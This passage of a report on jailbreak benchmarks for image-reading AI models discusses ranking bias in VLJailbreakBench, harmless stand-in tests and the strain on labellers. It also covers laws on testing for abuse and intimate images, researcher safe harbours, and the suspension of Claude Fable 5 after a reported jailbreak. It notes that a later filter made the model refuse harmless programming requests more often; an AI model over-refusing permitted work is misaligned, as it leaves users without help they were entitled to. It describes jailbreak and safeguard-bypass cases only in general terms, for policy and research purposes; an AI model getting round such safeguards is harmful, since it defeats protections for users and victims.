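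VLJailbreakBench has a different weakness: its model rankings partly reflect how the benchmark was built. The harder samples were selected because they had broken GPT-4o mini, so it is unsurprising that this model had the highest attack success rate of the 11 tested, at 72.2%. Gemini models also wrote the requests, produced the harder attacks and judged the answers, and several Gemini models were among the 11.

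### Safer substitutes

Researchers can avoid some harmful material by using a harmless request instead. For example, a tester could tell the family assistant not to reveal the date of Dana's party, then ask for the date in a picture. The tester could publish everything, because the date matters only to the family. This is a good way to find out whether a safeguard that checks typed text also checks text in images.

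A stand-in is a poor way to estimate how often the model would help with a real crime. Developers train models to refuse weapons requests, whereas the rule about the party is only an instruction, so the two may fail at very different rates. Success rates vary widely even among real harms. Liu and colleagues' attack succeeded on GPT-4.1 86.4% of the time for cybercrime but 41.8% for identity discrimination. A stand-in can show that a weakness exists, but testers still need some harmful requests to find out how serious it is.

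Blurring or describing an image works well in a paper, where readers only need to know what kind of picture the researchers used, but less well in the test itself. An attack that relies on words in a picture only works if the model can read them, and blurring could destroy the tiny changes in an optimised image. Blurring only the faces is a better compromise when the harmful meaning comes from an object or a sign, but it might remove what the test is meant to examine when the requests insult the people shown.

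A third option is to publish instructions for making the images and have each tester generate new ones. This keeps harmful images out of the benchmark release and prevents developers from memorising a fixed set. But the instructions may help attackers as much as the images would, and laboratories using different images can't compare their results as closely. If 70.2% of the images really were ambiguous, a tester would also have to generate about 336 to get 100 usable ones, and a person or a model would have to inspect them all to reject the rest.

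For most projects, it is probably best to publish harmless stand-ins that demonstrate the weakness and keep a smaller harmful set for approved testers. Projects can describe the contents of that set for everyone else.

### The strain on people who view and label the material

Niu's and Liu's papers both open with a warning about offensive or sensitive content. The warnings help readers, but the people who label the data see far more of this content than the few examples selected for the papers.

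Labellers in Appen's study each gave about 2,800 ratings on average, if nobody took part in both rounds. White Circle's team had fewer items to label, but some of its pictures were explicit or violent. These counts measure exposure but not distress, because many of the answers were harmless and people react differently to the rest. Finding out how much the work affects labellers would take interviews or regular surveys.

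Automatic judges can reduce how many pictures people have to view, but they can also make each hour of viewing worse. White Circle's reviewers checked pictures that a judge had already flagged, so they saw a much higher share of explicit ones than they would have in an unfiltered batch. A team that plans review work only by the number of pictures could underestimate the strain on reviewers.

To protect labellers, teams can show pictures small, blurred or in greyscale until more detail is needed, let people refuse particular subjects without losing pay, and divide the worst material among several people. Having several labellers also improves the data, because their disagreements show which items are unclear.

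Somebody has to check every regenerated set of images, so reusing a set that people have already labelled can save work. Sharing the labels and raw material with approved researchers would let a later team recheck a small sample instead of asking new people to look at everything again.

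## What the law forbids and whom it protects

Even approved researchers can't always share harmful material lawfully. For some kinds of image, the law may forbid the test, so the question of what to publish doesn't arise. For others, researchers are allowed to run the test, but a company's terms or a contract they have signed limits what they can do with the results.

### Sexual images of children

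In many countries it is a crime to make or possess a sexual image of a child, even if a computer generated it and the person had a good reason. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce such images may therefore break the law if it does.

More careful sampling doesn't solve this. Suppose a model produces an illegal image once in every 1,000 attack prompts. To have a 95% chance of detecting the flaw, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts, because

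$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

But detecting the flaw means producing at least one illegal image, so the tester also has a 95% chance of committing an offence.

A developer can avoid some of the risk by sending the prompts to the request filter with the image generator switched off. This shows which requests the filter would stop, but not what the generator would have drawn from the others or whether a second filter would have caught the finished picture.

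US federal law on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains that companies face legal risk if they test their models, even if they sincerely want to improve them. She describes red-teamers as working "with one hand tied behind their backs", while people who misuse the models ignore the law. Testing would still be useful after abuse images are removed from the training data, because a model might still be able to produce new ones.

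Arkansas and some other states have exempted adversarial testing from their laws on possessing this material, but the exemptions don't protect anyone from the stricter federal laws. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a rule that would let technology companies run these tests without fear of prosecution.

Several bills in Congress address other parts of the problem. The Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* describes a proposal by Senators Cornyn and Kim to protect companies that follow new guidelines in good faith, but the proposal concerns screening training data, not attacking finished models. In June 2026, according to MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026), two other senators sought to add several child-safety bills to the annual defence bill. One of these bills would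 let victims sue companies that host abuse material, which would give companies a stronger reason to look for flaws without reducing the legal risk of doing so.

### The British scheme for authorised testers

On 12 November 2025, the British government announced amendments on testing AI models for sexual images of children, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). The Home Office explained in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were legally blocked from running such tests or faced significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't find out when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

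Parliament included the scheme in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. The relevant part of the Act came into force on 29 June, but it only lets the government create a defence for testers. A tester will have that defence only after ministers write regulations, both Houses of Parliament approve them, and the government authorises that tester. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a promise to the Lords that testers would work under strict conditions and mandatory safeguards.

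The Act doesn't list who can apply. The *Delegated powers memorandum* refers to organisations with "a legitimate need" to test, and it allows the government to authorise its own staff. Ministers could charge fees, withdraw permission, and make it a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. Parliament wouldn't vote on each tester, because the Home Office wants to add new ones quickly.

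Requiring government authorisation seems a reasonable way to keep offenders from posing as researchers, but it also lets the government choose who can check whether a model is safe. A large developer could probably afford the fees and secure equipment, but a university group might not be able to. If the government authorises only developers, outsiders will have to trust the companies' own results.

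Permission to test may not cover sharing the images. The Act covers activities carried out "in connection with" testing, which could include sending an image to a second authorised laboratory for checking, but the regulations will have to settle this. They are very unlikely to let anyone publish the images.

### When a prompt could count as an illegal tool

Another part of the Act could affect the publication of attack prompts and code. It creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a "thing" made or adapted for creating, or helping to create, sexual images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence hadn't come into force by late August 2026.

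A "thing" includes a program and "information in electronic form". On a literal reading, this could cover a jailbreak prompt adapted to produce such images, or a program that writes such prompts. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence won't criminalise AI developers and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. Researchers can't be sure that a court would read the offence as narrowly.

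The Act provides a defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but defendants have to prove that this was their purpose. A researcher who gave the prompt only to the model's developer would probably find that much easier to prove than one who posted it publicly.

The Act also extends an existing ban on possessing guidance about abusing children to cover guidance on creating AI-generated images of abuse. This change hadn't come into force by late August either, and people with a legitimate reason to hold the material have a defence. Even so, a paper that explained such an attack step by step could create a legal problem for everyone who downloaded it.

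### The European Union

Criminal law in the European Union is mostly national. A 2011 directive required member states to criminalise producing or possessing sexual images of children, but let them allow defences, for example for scientific work. Laboratories in two member states that want to share a test set may therefore face different rules.

New EU bans on AI-generated sexual images of children and on intimate images made without consent apply from 2 December 2026. They give developers another reason to check their safeguards, but a tester who produces an illegal image still needs a defence under national criminal law.

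### Intimate images of adults

For adults, the law depends much more on consent. In England and Wales, it is a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, ask someone else to create one, or share one. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish such an image without consent, including one made with AI. The act doesn't cover private creation, though state laws may. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then releasing them to the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

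A tester can therefore use photographs of adults who have agreed to the test, but can't do the same with children. An adult who lets a researcher alter their photograph hasn't necessarily agreed to have the result published or passed to another laboratory.

The law on tools may be a more immediate problem for researchers who publish attacks. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years. As with tools for child abuse images, the definition includes programs and electronic information. A tool is covered if a reasonable person would think it was made or supplied for that use.

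A team might publish a program that finds prompts for getting past an image generator's nudity filter. If the program is for general safety testing, a reasonable person might not regard it as a tool for undressing people. Publishing a prompt written specifically to undress someone in an uploaded photograph would be much harder to defend.

The team would also have a defence if it had taken all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without consent. Gated access and checks on applicants would help show this, whereas an open download with a warning label probably wouldn't.

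The scheme for authorised testers could protect people from most of these offences, but not all. This is the position in England and Wales as of late August 2026:

| Act | Already an offence? | Could the testing defence cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Making or possessing a sexual image of a child | Yes | Yes |
| Making, possessing or supplying a tool for creating such images | Not yet | Yes |
| Creating or sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent | Yes | Yes |
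| Making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images | Yes | No |

The omission in the last row may matter little to someone who only tests a finished product, but people who build attack programs would have to rely on the "reasonable steps" defence or prove that they were trying to prevent crime. Ministers can add offences to the list, so they could close this gap without a new Act.

The same Act requires many online services to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report from the person shown. If this duty applies to a site that hosts benchmarks, the site may have to remove an image whether or not the researchers have a takedown policy.

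Governments have also acted against companies whose models produce these images. After people used Grok to undress others in photographs, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot and the EU and Britain opened investigations, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes, and sent it to the House. These measures pressure developers even when no researcher publishes an attack.

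### Testing without a company's permission

Most jailbreak research involves no illegal images, but it can still break a company's terms of service, which often forbid users from bypassing safeguards. A company may not be able to tell a careful tester from someone with bad intentions, because both send requests that the model should refuse and try again when it refuses.

The most likely penalty is a suspended account. A suspension can stop a study halfway, and if a university shares one account, the researcher's colleagues could lose access too. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5, its leading public model in June 2026, included monitoring to detect successful attacks and stop them quickly. IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it also keeps customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Keeping the data probably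 helps Anthropic repair the model, but makes it harder for testers to keep their attacks private.

Computer-access laws are a less likely but more serious danger. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Someone who types prompts into an account they are allowed to use is in a fairly strong legal position, even if the prompts break the terms of service. Their position is weaker if they open a new account to get around a ban.

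In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers. It was also written for research into security flaws, and it is not clear that a prompt that makes a chatbot write hateful text exposes such a flaw. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI.

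Some researchers sought more legal protection by asking for an exemption to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works. The exemption would have covered research on the trustworthiness of AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It found that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms rather than the ban on breaking locks, so an exemption wouldn't have helped much. The decision left researchers dependent on the companies' permission, though it didn't make red-teaming illegal.

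### Promises not to punish researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need both promises because a suspended account can prevent them from testing the model even if the company has agreed not to sue.

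Companies reasonably object that people misusing their systems could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a university, could review applicants, and that people could appeal against suspensions. Some companies already run their own access programmes, but they choose the testers themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists has used this work to argue that Congress should protect independent research on AI safety. It thinks companies' safety teams are too small to examine every risk of a general-purpose model, and wants the thousands of researchers at American universities to be able to help.

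HackerOne has since written a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for companies to adopt. CyberScoop reports that the document builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier framework for ordinary software. A standard text would save researchers from interpreting different terms for each company, but it applies only to companies that adopt it.

A company that promises not to punish researchers can give up its own right to sue them or close their accounts, but it can't permit them to make images that the criminal law forbids. Its promise also doesn't bind other companies whose models have the same flaw. A researcher who tests one attack on four companies' models may be safe from one company and at risk from the other three.

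### What bounty contracts forbid

Researchers who join a company's bounty programme usually get clear permission to attack its model, and possibly a payment, but they may have to give up the right to publish. Under the Anthropic agreement that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, they give up the right to publish even jailbreaks the company has fixed.

Such an agreement restricts more than the dangerous parts of the work. A participant may need permission even to explain in general terms why a safeguard failed, or to say that the company took six months to respond. Someone who found the same jailbreak outside the programme could publish that information, though they might have broken the terms of service to get it.

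Researchers who want to publish should read the agreement before they join, because they may not be able to choose a different form of release afterwards. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The events that led to the new channel followed from one reported jailbreak. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a less restricted version. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

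The finding came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* relays reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, helped take the matter to the government and that the discussions reached the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic reportedly resisted a request to fix the problem because it disagreed about how severe it was. These details are less certain than the order, which Anthropic confirmed the same day.

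Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. From what it had seen, Anthropic said, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the technique had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic called it at most a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said defenders use the same ability every day.

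Later reporting makes the finding look somewhat more serious. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic confirmed the researchers had got around the model's safeguards, which is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense of the word. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

A real jailbreak may still add very little to what attackers can do. After an investigation with the government, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. This is fairly good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers no new ability.

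It is weaker evidence about the technique. If the same request had also worked on harder targets, Fable 5 might have found flaws that the smaller models couldn't. Anthropic considered the bypass too narrow for that, but the public has to rely mostly on the company's account. Outside researchers couldn't repeat the test while both models were offline.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. According to The Decoder, the filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and users had already complained that the model refused too much.

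The episode could make some researchers less willing to report flaws. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak may not want to cause a worldwide shutdown, especially if colleagues use the model for their work. Foreign researchers have another reason to hesitate, because an order like this one would cut off their own access. Companies might also be more reluctant to invite outside tests if a disputed finding can take a new product off the market.

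The government acted on this report within days, while many people who write to AI companies get only an automatic reply. That quick response could encourage others, but few researchers have a chief executive who can reach the Treasury Secretary. Those without such contacts may conclude that publishing is the only way to get a similar response.

If the government explained what would justify another suspension, and researchers knew in advance that a narrow jailbreak with little effect would lead to a repair rather than a ban, they would have less reason to keep such a jailbreak to themselves.
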